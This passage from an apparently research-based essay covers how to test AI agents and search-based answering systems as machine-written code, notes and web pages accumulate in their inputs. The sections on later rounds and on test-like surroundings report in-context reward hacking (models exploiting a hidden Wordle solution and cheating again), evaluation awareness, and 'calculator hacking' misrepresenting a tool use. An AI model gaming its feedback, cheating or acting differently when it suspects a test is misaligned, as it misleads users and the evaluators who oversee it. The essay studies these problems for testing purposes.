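| Memory wiped before every session | The total effect of keeping a memory, including the planted error |
| Correct version of the planted note | The effect of the error itself |
| A person edits the memory between sessions | The effect of human review |
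| Only the planted note deleted, at session 25 | The effect of keeping that note after session 25 |

The comparison with a wiped memory shows whether memory helps overall despite the error. Useful notes can hide the error's harm in that comparison. The comparison with the correct note shows whether the error does harm, because the starting memories are otherwise identical.

If the editor in the human-edited run knows about the planted error, the test measures how well the agent recovers after a perfect correction. To measure ordinary review, the tester should use an editor who knows no more than a typical user and spends no more time reviewing. The editor may also add useful notes, so the tester should record additions and deletions separately.

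The saved files then provide estimates of *r* and *c*. Suppose the runs contain 600 observations of a wrong note at the start of a session, followed by 60 copies and 30 deletions. The estimates are *r* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval for *r* − *c* runs from about 0.02 to 0.08, even if the observations are independent. After 50 sessions, one wrong note could become anywhere from about 3 to 49. Because small errors in the rates compound, a developer who expects customers to keep a memory for 50 sessions should run the test for 50 sessions rather than extrapolate from ten.

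## Testing search and answering on a web filled with model output

An agent loads its own notes automatically, but a web page reaches the model's input only if the search system selects it. A system that answers from the web usually starts with a retriever, which searches an index for pages that match the question. A second model, called a re-ranker, may then improve their order. The top results go into the context window, and the language model writes an answer that cites some of them.

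Machine-written text can gain influence over an answer at three stages. The search system may rank it above human-written pages that are just as useful. Selection can then turn a small lead into a large one, because if the system gives the model only the top ten pages, the eleventh has no influence. The model may also rely on some of those ten more than others, which affects what it cites. A tester who knows only how many cited pages are machine-written can't tell which stage is responsible.

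### Whether retrievers favour machine-written text

Older retrievers such as BM25 score a page by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words extra weight. Neural retrievers convert the question and the page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare those, so they can match a page that uses different words from the question.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether either type of search system favours text written by a model. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages, then searched the originals and rewrites together. People who compared samples of the two versions nearly always judged them equally relevant.

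On the scientific abstracts, the neural retriever TAS-B ranked a relevant rewrite first for 31.7% of questions and a relevant original first for 20.0%. The gap was wider for the neural re-ranker monoT5, at 39.7% and 19.7%. BM25 ranked originals first more often, at 26.7% compared with 21.0% for rewrites. Dai and colleagues called the preference for rewrites source bias and suggested that neural retrievers match model text more easily because they are built on similar language models.

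Later work traces much of the bias to training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that all the neural retrievers in the original study had trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. They compared retrievers before and after this training. For questions about the scientific abstracts, the retriever Contriever at first ranked a relevant original first 27.7% of the time and a relevant rewrite first 22.7% of the time. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers without this training favoured human text in one collection and model text in the other.

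Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences could be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. For example, BCE mostly favoured human text, while GTE mostly favoured model text.

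Huang and colleagues attribute the bias to a shortcut in the training data. The passages people had marked as relevant tended to be more fluent than the rest of MS MARCO and to use slightly more specific words. Model text shares both features, so a retriever that learns to treat them as signs of relevance will also favour model text.

Researchers disagree about how much fluency explains. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the bias to low perplexity, meaning the text is easy for a language model to predict. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the trained retrievers themselves and found that it agreed with relevance only about as often as chance. Huang and colleagues found higher scores for more predictable text across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, but the strongest correlation was −0.033. At that strength, perplexity would account for about 0.1% of the variation in scores,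 so it can't explain much of the bias by itself.

How much the bias varies between retrievers matters more to a developer than its cause. The rewriting test is easy to repeat on the retriever a product uses, and needs repeating whenever that retriever changes. A biased retriever may also be fixable. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the training examples, and separately by removing part of the embeddings afterwards.

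### Why accuracy can hold steady while the sources change

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated rounds of search and answering with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each round, the models answered questions from search results, and the simulation then added their answers to the search index for the next round. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

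The design made some of this decline likely. It added no new human text, and the first round added five model answers per question. At that rate, each question would have about 50 by the tenth round, enough to fill the top 50.

Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% on one question set and 19.4% on another, but the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before. By the tenth round, nearly all the top results contained the right answer when the model answered correctly, and almost none did when it answered wrongly. Few answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Average accuracy was steady partly because the models kept making the same errors, and the pages that could have corrected them had dropped out of the top results.

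In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied a similar change with newer models. The researchers, who work for the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote 20 articles per question in the style of a content farm, which mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. Each article combined a random selection of the original pages.

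The experiment added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, so the synthetic share of the pool rose from zero to 67%. When BM25 ranked the results, the synthetic share grew further at each later stage:

| Round | Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten results | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
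| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |

By round 20, BM25 chose 8.1 synthetic pages out of ten, while a random choice would have included 6.7 on average. When a language model was the ranker, synthetic pages made up 80% of the results and 82% of the citations. At that point, 70.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 68.4% at the start.

BM25 had favoured human text in the earlier rewriting test. The result probably reversed here because Yu and colleagues told the article generator to include rare keywords from the original pages, and BM25 rewards such words. A word-matching retriever therefore offers little protection against pages written to rank well.

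The steady accuracy is less surprising given that the synthetic pages were more often correct. GPT-5-mini, a larger model than the one that wrote them, judged 66.8% of the synthetic pages correct and 51.7% of the originals. An article that merges several pages has more chances to include the right answer. If the ranking didn't favour correct pages within either group, the share of correct pages in the top ten would rise from 52% to

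0.81 × 66.8% + 0.19 × 51.7% ≈ 64%.

The evidence had improved considerably by this measure, but the answers had not, possibly because all the articles drew on the same ten originals, so reading eight of them added little independent evidence. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The second scenario used deliberately misleading pages. A model drafted an appealing article, then replaced facts with plausible errors. These pages made up 24% of BM25's top ten results at round 10 and 19% at round 20, but almost none of the language-model ranker's. The answering model hardly ever cited them. Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, but this could be chance, since accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with the language-model ranker, which kept nearly all the misleading pages out. The small rise to 70.2% in the first scenario could also be chance.

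This experiment shows what happens as synthetic pages accumulate, but it isn't a complete feedback loop because none of those pages came from the system's earlier answers. The original pages came from a live search engine, so some may have been machine-written too.

### How repeated rounds narrow the answers

Druck and Smith did feed a model's answers back to it. In each round of their simulations, a model answered a question ten times from a set of source pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. They tried three designs:

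- In Replace All, new articles replaced every source page after each round, for ten rounds.
- In Replace One, a single new article replaced one of the original pages in each round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, the articles joined a pool that still held the original pages, and a search step chose the ten best-matching passages. This ran for 30 rounds.

One question, about broadcasters on the live-video platform Twitch, was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In round 1 of Replace One, GPT-5.2 answered ten times from the original pages. All ten answers named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. After each round, an article based on one of that round's answers replaced an original page, and GPT-5.2 answered ten more times. By round 5, all ten answers named the same set of streamers, which included xQc but not Ninja, a frequent choice at first.

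Luck plays a large part in which streamers keep being named. Half the first answers named xQc, so the article had about an even chance of including him. If it did, the next ten answers and the next article were more likely to name him. Nine separate runs on this question ended with different sets of streamers. The policing urn behaved similarly: a few early draws determined where the officer kept going.

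Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% ended in what they call RAG collapse. For questions that compare products, places or people, a run collapsed when all ten answers in a round named the same ones. For more general questions, it collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The published rates imply that about 8% of the runs met these definitions in round 1, before the model had read any of its own articles.

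The Search design is the most realistic, and between 74% and 83% of its runs collapsed, depending on the model version and the kind of question. Other companies' models also collapsed under Replace One. Gemini 3 Pro's collapse rate was 80% on comparison questions and 69% on general ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 92% on comparison questions and 98% on general ones. Runs were somewhat less likely to collapse when the first answer was longer and named more things.

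Including a single self-authored article among the sources had a large effect. On comparison questions under Replace One, the share of runs that had collapsed rose from 3% in round 1 to 22.8% in round 2, when that article was present. The share was only slightly higher, at 28.7%, when self-authored articles replaced all the sources.

That comparison may overstate the effect of the single page. The articles in Replace All came from several different answers, so they kept some of the original variety, while a single article presents only one answer. Even so, the jump from 3% to 22.8% is striking because the model could still read most of the original pages.

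As a control, Druck and Smith repeated the process without adding any self-authored pages. They report, without figures, that the answers didn't collapse and showed only the usual random variation. This rules out repeated questioning as the cause. But any new article that answers the question directly might have had a similar effect, whoever wrote it. To check, a tester could in each round add an article of the same length and format written by a person or another model.

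### Whether models favour their own pages

To find out why one page mattered so much, Druck and Smith compared citation rates in round 2 of Replace One. The rate for self-authored articles was 38.9%. Machine authorship alone made little difference, since the rate was 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as machine-written and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written.

The self-authored articles also answered the questions more directly, and GPT-5.2 rated them 1.23 points higher for this on a five-point scale. But even among pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for originals. After adjustment for eight quality scores, the rate was about 26 percentage points higher for self-authored articles.

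Druck and Smith suggest that the cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. They cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models acting as judges can recognise their own writing and rate it higher. That study looked at how models judge the quality of a text, and a model looking for an answer might behave differently.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 human-written passages alongside each model's own paraphrases of them. Both models rated the quality of their own versions higher. When asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 no longer significantly preferred its own versions, but Llama 2 still did.

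The researchers then had the models answer questions from two passages. When both passages contained the correct answer, neither model strongly favoured its own. Order often mattered more. GPT-3.5 chose the first passage 64–69% of the time. When a model's own passage was wrong and the human one was right, the model used the human one in 67–81% of cases.

Self-preference was stronger when every passage was wrong. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 chose its own wrong passage over a wrong human-written one 64% of the time. A model could face this situation with questions like the one about Google's imaginary "Perspective" update, where every page a search returns may repeat the same invention.

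A smaller test by Chen, Jin and colleagues is closer to the RAG collapse experiment. The models wrote passages directly from a question and its correct answer instead of paraphrasing a human text. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other, while Llama 2 preferred them 38% and 57%. Druck and Smith similarly made their articles by giving the model a question and an answer to expand. Their pages may have been so influential partly because they fitted the question so closely.

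*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) also found that models favour generated text when it conflicts with retrieved text, and examined similarity to the question and completeness as possible reasons. The adjustment for quality scores accounts for such features only roughly, and it doesn't account for a self-authored article agreeing with the answer the model was likely to give anyway. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model favours the content of its articles or their style.

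A tester could use four articles per question to check whether a model favors sources that share its writing style or sources that agree with it. The candidate model writes one article that gives its usual answer and one that gives a different but reasonable answer. Another model then writes two articles giving the same two answers. If the candidate cites its own two articles most, it is probably responding to style. If it cites the two articles with its usual answer most, it is responding to agreement.

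The result would affect the choice of remedy, because filtering out machine-written pages could help if style is the cause but would do little if agreement is. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for the best films and write an article around its list. The article would repeat the model's answer in human prose, so a detector of machine-written text would not flag it.

### How closely the simulations resemble the web

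None of these simulations added new independent pages. The Search design has ten original pages, so 29 added articles would make up about 74% of the pool by the final round. On the real web, people would keep writing about new streamers and changing audiences. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have required many more assumptions.

Their citation rates allow a rough estimate of how much fresh pages would help. A self-authored page had about 4.75 times the citation rate of an average original. If nine independent pages appeared for every self-authored one, and this ratio stayed the same, self-authored pages would receive

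4.75 / (4.75 + 9) ≈ 35%

of citations while making up only 10% of the pages. Fresh material would weaken the loop, but the model's own pages would still have far more influence than their numbers suggest. Whether the answers would then collapse is unknown.

The articles also stayed unusually close to the model's answers. The model had to expand each answer without changing it, and every article addressed the same question that was later used in the test. Real publishers edit drafts, add their own opinions and write for many searches. They also use different models, though this may not preserve variety. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation, *LLM Web Dynamics*, in which different models that shared a retrieval database became more alike.

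Some design choices made collapse less likely. In early trials, collapse was faster when the sources were raw answers rather than articles written from them, and when longer passages were retrieved. Some of the original pages may also have come from the same model, which would make the starting answers less varied and the measured change smaller.

Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which has an interest in the result, because the finding that one well-matched page can change a chatbot's answers is good advertising for its services. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and they have published their raw data for others to check. An independent repeat would be especially useful if it included pages by other models and a steady supply of new pages by people. The simulations are good evidence that a model's own pages can narrow its answers, but they give little indication of how quickly this would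 happen on the web.

### What to measure besides accuracy

Accuracy and variety need separate measurements, but each of the two 2026 simulations measured only one. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy but inferred the loss of variety from the growing share of synthetic content. Druck and Smith measured variety, but many of their questions have no single correct answer. *Spiral of Silence* measured both in the same runs and found that the top search results became more alike while accuracy stayed level, although the models it used are now old.

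For factual questions, a tester should track the result on each question as well as the average score. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after machine-written pages are added to the pages it searches. It may have corrected ten old errors and made ten new ones, or it may have kept the same 30 errors throughout. In the second case, the tester should check whether the search results still include any page with the right answer. If they don't, the system can no longer use the results to correct those errors.

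For open questions, the tester can ask the same question ten times before the change and ten times after it. The overlap measure from the recommender simulations can be applied to the items that two answers name, instead of the items that two users chose. The average over all pairs in each set of ten shows how much the answers vary. The tester needs the figure from before the change because high overlap can reflect real agreement among the sources. A rise in overlap is more informative if the only change was to add machine-written copies of what the sources already said.

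The number of citations can also mislead, because ten pages may all descend from one article. A better count is the effective number of sources,

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …),

where each *s* is the share of citations that trace back to one original source. If six of ten citations trace back to the same article and the other four are independent, the effective number is 1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5. Tracing pages like this is difficult on the live web, but easy in a test where the developer adds the pages and records what each one came from.

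The same records show the machine-written share of the pool, of the retrieved pages and of the citations. If the share jumps between the pool and the retrieved pages, the cause is probably the retriever, which the developer may be able to replace without changing the language model. A jump between the retrieved pages and the citations probably comes from the language model, so the developer would have to change its instructions or training. In the BM25 runs by Yu and colleagues, the share rose from 67% to 81% and then to 87%, so replacing the retriever would have addressed only part of the increase.

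## Building a test environment that resembles the future

A developer can vary the machine-written share of a test's code or pages, but has to decide which shares are worth testing. A model released today may still be in use a year from now, when its surroundings could be quite different. A projected environment is a test environment built to resemble the expected deployment environment at a stated later date. The coding and search experiments already contain most of the parts needed to build one, but none combines them all.

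| Step | How far published tests go | What a developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a date and a use | Each benchmark covers a use, but has no target date | The date |
| 2. Project the machine-written share as a range | Visokay and colleagues measured past growth on the web | A projection for the product's own inputs |
| 3. Choose who wrote the material | Patel and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Druck and Smith all had models read their own output | Predecessors and rivals |
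| 4. Generate several generations | Druck and Smith ran up to 30 rounds of web articles, and Pan and colleagues up to two earlier code changes | Longer chains of code with a human-written match |
| 5. Run paired tests at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Yu and colleagues raised the share of pages from 0 to 67%, while the paired coding tests compared only two versions | The full range, especially for code |
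| 6. Read the slope as an estimate of sensitivity | None | The whole step |

### From a date to a slope

A developer who wants to know how a new coding agent will perform a year from now should test it on the tasks customers will use it for, because the harm from agent-written code seems to depend on the type of task. Patel and colleagues tested four models and found that building on agent code lowered average success by about 4 percentage points on bug fixes, 6 on new features and 8 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Only 70 tasks were pure refactoring, so the ranking is tentative. Still, testing a refactoring tool only on bug fixes could make it look safer than it is.

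Suppose the developer's logs show that the machine-written share of the code its agents read rose from 20% to 35% over the past year. If the share rises half as much next year, it will reach about 43%, and if it rises twice as much, it will reach 65%. The developer should plan for that whole range because the projection is uncertain.

Testers must also choose whether the candidate model, its predecessor or a rival writes the material, because their output is not interchangeable. Kraishan found that the typical change by Codex, Devin or a person added no comment lines, while comments made up roughly 4–8% of a typical change by Cursor, Copilot or Claude Code. Claude Code also nested its code more deeply. These differences may be harmless, but they are a reason to test each model's material separately before testing a mixture.

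To produce several generations, the developer lets the chosen author make a series of changes to a human-written project, saves the result, and starts the next series from there. The comparison version comes from the history of the project's human developers. The later tasks must be fair to both versions, so Pan and colleagues checked that the task instructions did not depend on details of how the human developers had written earlier changes. In their test, the disadvantage of building on agent code was larger after two earlier changes than after one. Two results aren't enough to tell whether the disadvantage would soon level off, so a developer should keep adding generations until it does, or until the chain is as long as the one expected by the target date.

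For the paired tests, the developer makes five versions of each project and gives the agent the same task in each. A function that is machine-written in the 25% version should stay machine-written in the 50% version, so that the two differ only in the added material.

The percentages should refer to the code the agent reads during the task, because a share of the whole repository can be very misleading. In SWE-Maintain, the typical project had 1,744 lines of Python and the typical developer's change touched 17 of them, about 1%. If the agents' changes were of similar size, the 5.6-point loss occurred in repositories where people had written almost all the code. CodeThread replaced an average of 3.5 functions per task. Both tests worked because the next task usually depended on the replaced code, but neither shows what happens when all the code an agent reads is machine-written.

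Suppose the agent's success rates at the five shares are 60%, 59%, 57%, 56% and 54%. The best-fitting straight line falls by 6 percentage points as the share goes from 0 to 100%. An increase in the share from today's 35% to the projected 43–65% would then lower the success rate by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

A straight line can also mislead. If the rates were 60% at the first four shares and 48% at the last, the line would fall by 9.6 points and predict a loss of up to 2.9 points in the projected range, where the test found none. A small share can also have a large effect, as a single self-authored page among ten sources did in the search simulations, so a search test should include a 10% version.

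The slope measures only how the surroundings affect the model, which is half of the feedback loop. For the other half, the developer has to examine what the model adds. Suppose that in the fully human version, 3% of the existing code and 4% of the agent's new code are flawed, and that in the fully machine-written version, the shares are 8% and 6%. An increase of five percentage points in flawed existing code then goes with an increase of two points in flawed new code. That ratio, 0.4, is low enough for disturbances to shrink.

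### How many tasks the test needs

Each pair of runs scores +1 if the agent succeeds only on the human version, −1 if it succeeds only on the machine-written version, and 0 if the outcomes match. The average score is the gap, *d*. If a share *D* of the pairs disagree, the scores have a variance of *D* − *d*², and with *n* independent pairs the standard error of the gap is

√((*D* − *d*²) / *n*).

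A test has 80% power if it would detect a real gap of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, this requires the gap to be about 2.8 times its standard error. To detect a gap of 5.6 points, the standard error must therefore be 2 points. If 20% of the pairs disagree,

*n* = (0.20 − 0.056²) / 0.02² ≈ 492,

or about 490 pairs. Roughly 98 of them would disagree, with 63 favouring the human version and 35 the machine-written one.

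The assumed 20% is realistic. In CodeThread, 18% of pairs disagreed, and in SWE-Maintain, 21% did by the stricter measure, which also counts failures of earlier tests.

Smaller gaps take many more pairs to detect. A 2.8-point gap would take about 1,990 pairs, while a 14-point gap would take 72. A test with 100 pairs would have a margin of error of almost 9 points either way, so finding no significant gap would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

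Tasks from the same project are not fully independent, which also raises the number of pairs needed. Pan and colleagues allow for this in the interval they give for their 14-point gap, which is about 10% wider than the formula would produce. That means roughly 20% more pairs, or about 590 in the main example.

Testing 490 tasks at five shares with three different authors would take 6,370 runs, even if all three use the same human-written (0%) version. Running only the 0% and 100% versions first needs fewer runs, 1,960, and the middle shares can be added for any author whose material changes the results. This plan could miss harm that occurs only at the middle shares, for example if agents struggle with two conflicting styles.

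### Faults that take several rounds to appear

Reward hacking, or chasing a score at the user's expense, can develop while a model's weights stay fixed. The model revises its work in response to feedback, and if the feedback is flawed, each revision can move further from the user's aim. *COBALT* (2026) credits the idea of in-context reward hacking to 2024 papers by McKee-Reid and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues (not the Pan group behind SWE-Maintain). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the score could keep rising while the real quality fell.

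The problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. When *COBALT* gave them incorrect test cases as feedback on their code, it still found a considerable amount of this behaviour.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows why the number of rounds matters. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played ten-game series of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept their memory between games. The environment contained a hidden solution they could exploit. The models often played several games before they found it, and once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

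A test of one game would have missed much of this. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of discovering a shortcut in each round and always uses it afterwards. Only 10% of one-round tests would reveal the shortcut, compared with 65% of ten-round tests. A projected environment should therefore let the candidate work through many rounds of its own feedback, even if the machine-written material already comes from several generations.

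### Authors that do not exist yet

Much of the material that a model will process next year will come from models that no one has released yet. A developer can't sample their output, but can look for a trend among existing models. Suppose the success rate falls by 9 points on material from a model released two years ago, 7 points on material from last year's model, and 6 points on material from the candidate. Next year's material would probably cause a smaller drop, so the developer could use 6 points as a cautious estimate. If the drops were 3, 9 and 5 points, there would be no clear trend, and the forecast should cover at least the range from 3 to 9 points.

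This extrapolation assumes that the next models will differ from current ones about as much as current ones differ from each other. A new kind of product, such as one that rewrites whole repositories overnight, could make that assumption false. No published test appears to have used this extrapolation, so its accuracy is unknown.

### Surroundings that look like a test

A model may behave differently if it notices that a projected environment is artificial. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easy ordinary tests are to recognise by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking it to identify the tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT use. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request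 to produce a file called solution.py. It identified 100% of the SWE-bench records as tests, and since CodeThread uses tasks from the SWE-bench family, its tasks are probably just as easy to recognise.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests, though recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour. The problem may grow with further training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a later one.

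A paired test offers some protection because, if both versions look equally artificial and the model tries equally hard in both, the effect of artificiality on its score largely cancels out. This protection weakens if the machine-written version looks more like a test than the human one. To check, the developer can have a model classify records from all five versions as tests or real use. If it labels 60% as tests at every machine-written share, the slope is probably sound. If that rate rises from 60% to 90% as the share increases, the slope mixes the effect of machine-written material with the effect of looking like a test, and the developer should make the material more realistic before relying on the slope.

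### Real requests in projected surroundings

Replaying past conversations avoids much of the artificiality. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how common each would be after release. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on the model's real replies. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

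Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

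Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. If the replay system had been perfect, using conversations from the previous model's deployment would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. This suggests that chat requests changed fairly little between releases. But the sample left out business customers, file attachments and OpenAI's coding product Codex. Agents that work on shared files are more likely to encounter machine-written material.

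For coding agents, the researchers had to recreate the tools too, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. The second model had a copy of the code from the time of the original session and records of earlier tool responses. When another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

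Even realistic replay shows past requests in their original environment. A developer could keep the real requests but change the environment, either by giving the simulator a copy of the project with more machine-written code or by adding machine-written pages to the search results. The files and functions that a request mentions would have to keep their names, as they do in CodeThread. Replaying real requests and changing the environment already work separately, but nobody seems to have published a test that combines them.

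The Williams method also regenerates only one turn of a conversation, so it can show how a model reacts to changed surroundings but not how those surroundings change as the model keeps working. A developer still needs the longer chains to test that.

### Frozen pages and the live web

Tests of search agents face a similar choice between control and realism. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) uses 830 of them and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking that the collection held the evidence for each answer. On average, each question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 that could distract the agent.

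A fixed set of documents makes comparisons fair, because every agent searches the same material. It also lets researchers change one part at a time, such as the retriever. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with the BM25 retriever and 70.1% with a stronger one. On the live web, a tester can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent, a change to the search engine or a helpful new page. But a fixed set leaves out the drift that a projected environment is supposed to include.

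The developer can put the drift back in measured amounts by adding machine-written pages to the frozen collection. A 25% share would take about 33,400 pages, and a 75% share about 300,600. For 100%, the developer would have to replace the original documents with rewrites that preserve the evidence, or the questions would have no answer. Because Chen and colleagues labelled the evidence documents, the developer can also see whether an agent stops finding them as the collection grows. Questions that the model can answer from memory need separate treatment, because changes to the collection may have little effect on them. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without searching.

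The live web includes drift, but nobody controls that drift, and a test can add to it. In March 2026 Anthropic described this happening with BrowseComp. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search on the site into a permanent public page with the search terms in its address. Agents working on the questions had sent queries to such sites and left pages behind. A later agent with the same question could then find those pages through an ordinary web search.

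Even without containing the answer, the pages could reveal how earlier agents had broken down a problem and what they suspected. Agents given the same question tend to try similar searches, so the pages accumulated where later agents were likely to look. One agent worked out that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle and left the pages. Blocking individual addresses was not enough, because new searches can create new pages.

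The measured effect on scores was tiny. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that an improved check had found unintended solutions to 11 problems in a test where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and eight answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches the loss of three questions out of 1,266. The correction covers all unintended solutions, so it doesn't show how many, if any, involved the shopping pages.

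The episode matters more as an example of a return path that few testers would have thought of. Testers could therefore use frozen pages to measure known effects and the live web to look for new ones. In live tests, the developer should save every page the agent receives so researchers can later trace the source of a strange answer.

### Checking the method against the past

A backtest applies a forecasting method to a past period. A developer would use only data available at the end of 2023 to build a projected environment for 2026, then compare it with the real one. The comparison should cover the share of machine-written material, the character of that material and its effect on a model. The model must have existed in 2023 and still run unchanged, like Llama 2, whose weights are openly available. If the model's score drops 3 points in the projected environment and 10 in the real one, the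 projection has left out something important.

The web figures already allow a rough backtest of the share, but only from 2025. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, after growth of 4.6 points a year. Continuing at that rate would have given 18% by August 2026, but their estimate for that month was 23.6%. A range based on halving and doubling the growth rate would have run from 14% to 25%, which barely included the result. This is a single case, and a forecaster in 2025 would not have had these estimates because the study came later.

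Williams and colleagues ran the nearest published test of the effect on a model. They replayed conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, with three GPT-5 models to forecast misbehaviour rates, then compared the forecasts with real rates in 2025 and 2026. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, so requests about two years old were still useful. Age may not explain the whole difference, because the people in WildChat had agreed to share their chats in return for free access and may have used the models differently. The researchers also did not adjust the old conversations to reflect how requests might change.

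Hindsight is a problem for any backtest, because people who build a "2023 forecast" today know what happened next. Choosing the rules in advance and applying them to several periods, such as 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025, makes it harder to tune the method to a known result.

### Whether any fixed test can be enough

A sceptic can argue that no fixed test, even one built by a method with a perfect record on past data, could anticipate a world that the candidate model's own release will change. How much code and text the model adds will depend on how popular it becomes. Customers, publishers and rival companies will also react to it, as Soundslice did to ChatGPT, and a fixed test contains none of these reactions. Williams and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and warn that the results don't show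 robustness to sudden changes in what models can do.

Measuring sensitivity doesn't require an exact forecast, though the objection is a good reason to distrust one. If the success rate falls by 6 points as the share of machine-written code rises from 0 to 100%, a 20-point error in the projected share changes the predicted success rate by only 1.2 points. If it falls by 40 points, the same error changes the prediction by 8 points. The developer can therefore use the slope to judge how accurate the projection has to be. The exact future share would matter much less if the slope were nearly flat with material from several authors. A steep slope would be a warning even if nobody could say when the share would rise.

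This reply works only for features that the developer has thought to vary. Before March 2026, a careful tester might have measured how sensitive a model was to machine-written articles, code and notes, but not to pages that shops create from other agents' searches. Features can also interact, so a model that handles machine-written code and its own old notes might fail when the notes describe the code wrongly. A developer can test the most likely combinations, but there will always be too many to test them all.

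## Judging whether drift is slow enough to monitor and correct

Developers can't test for every change in a model's surroundings before release, but they can watch for changes afterwards and respond. Whether this is enough depends on three times. The change time is how long drift takes to do more harm than the developer will accept. The detection time is how long the developer takes to notice the drift, and the correction time is how long a fix then takes to work. Monitoring is enough if

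detection time + correction time < change time.

In an invented example, an agent's failure rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a month and the developer will accept a total rise of 3 points, so the change time is six months. If the developer notices after three months and needs one more to fix the problem, the rise peaks at about 2 points. If the fix takes four months, the rise reaches 3.5 points before it stops.

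### How fast each loop can change

An agent's memory can change within hours, because the agent may rewrite it after every session. An agent that ran ten-minute sessions back to back would finish 50 in just over eight hours. In the invented example of the wrong note, one note became about eleven in 50 sessions.

A codebase can change in days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to port Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He reports that porting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

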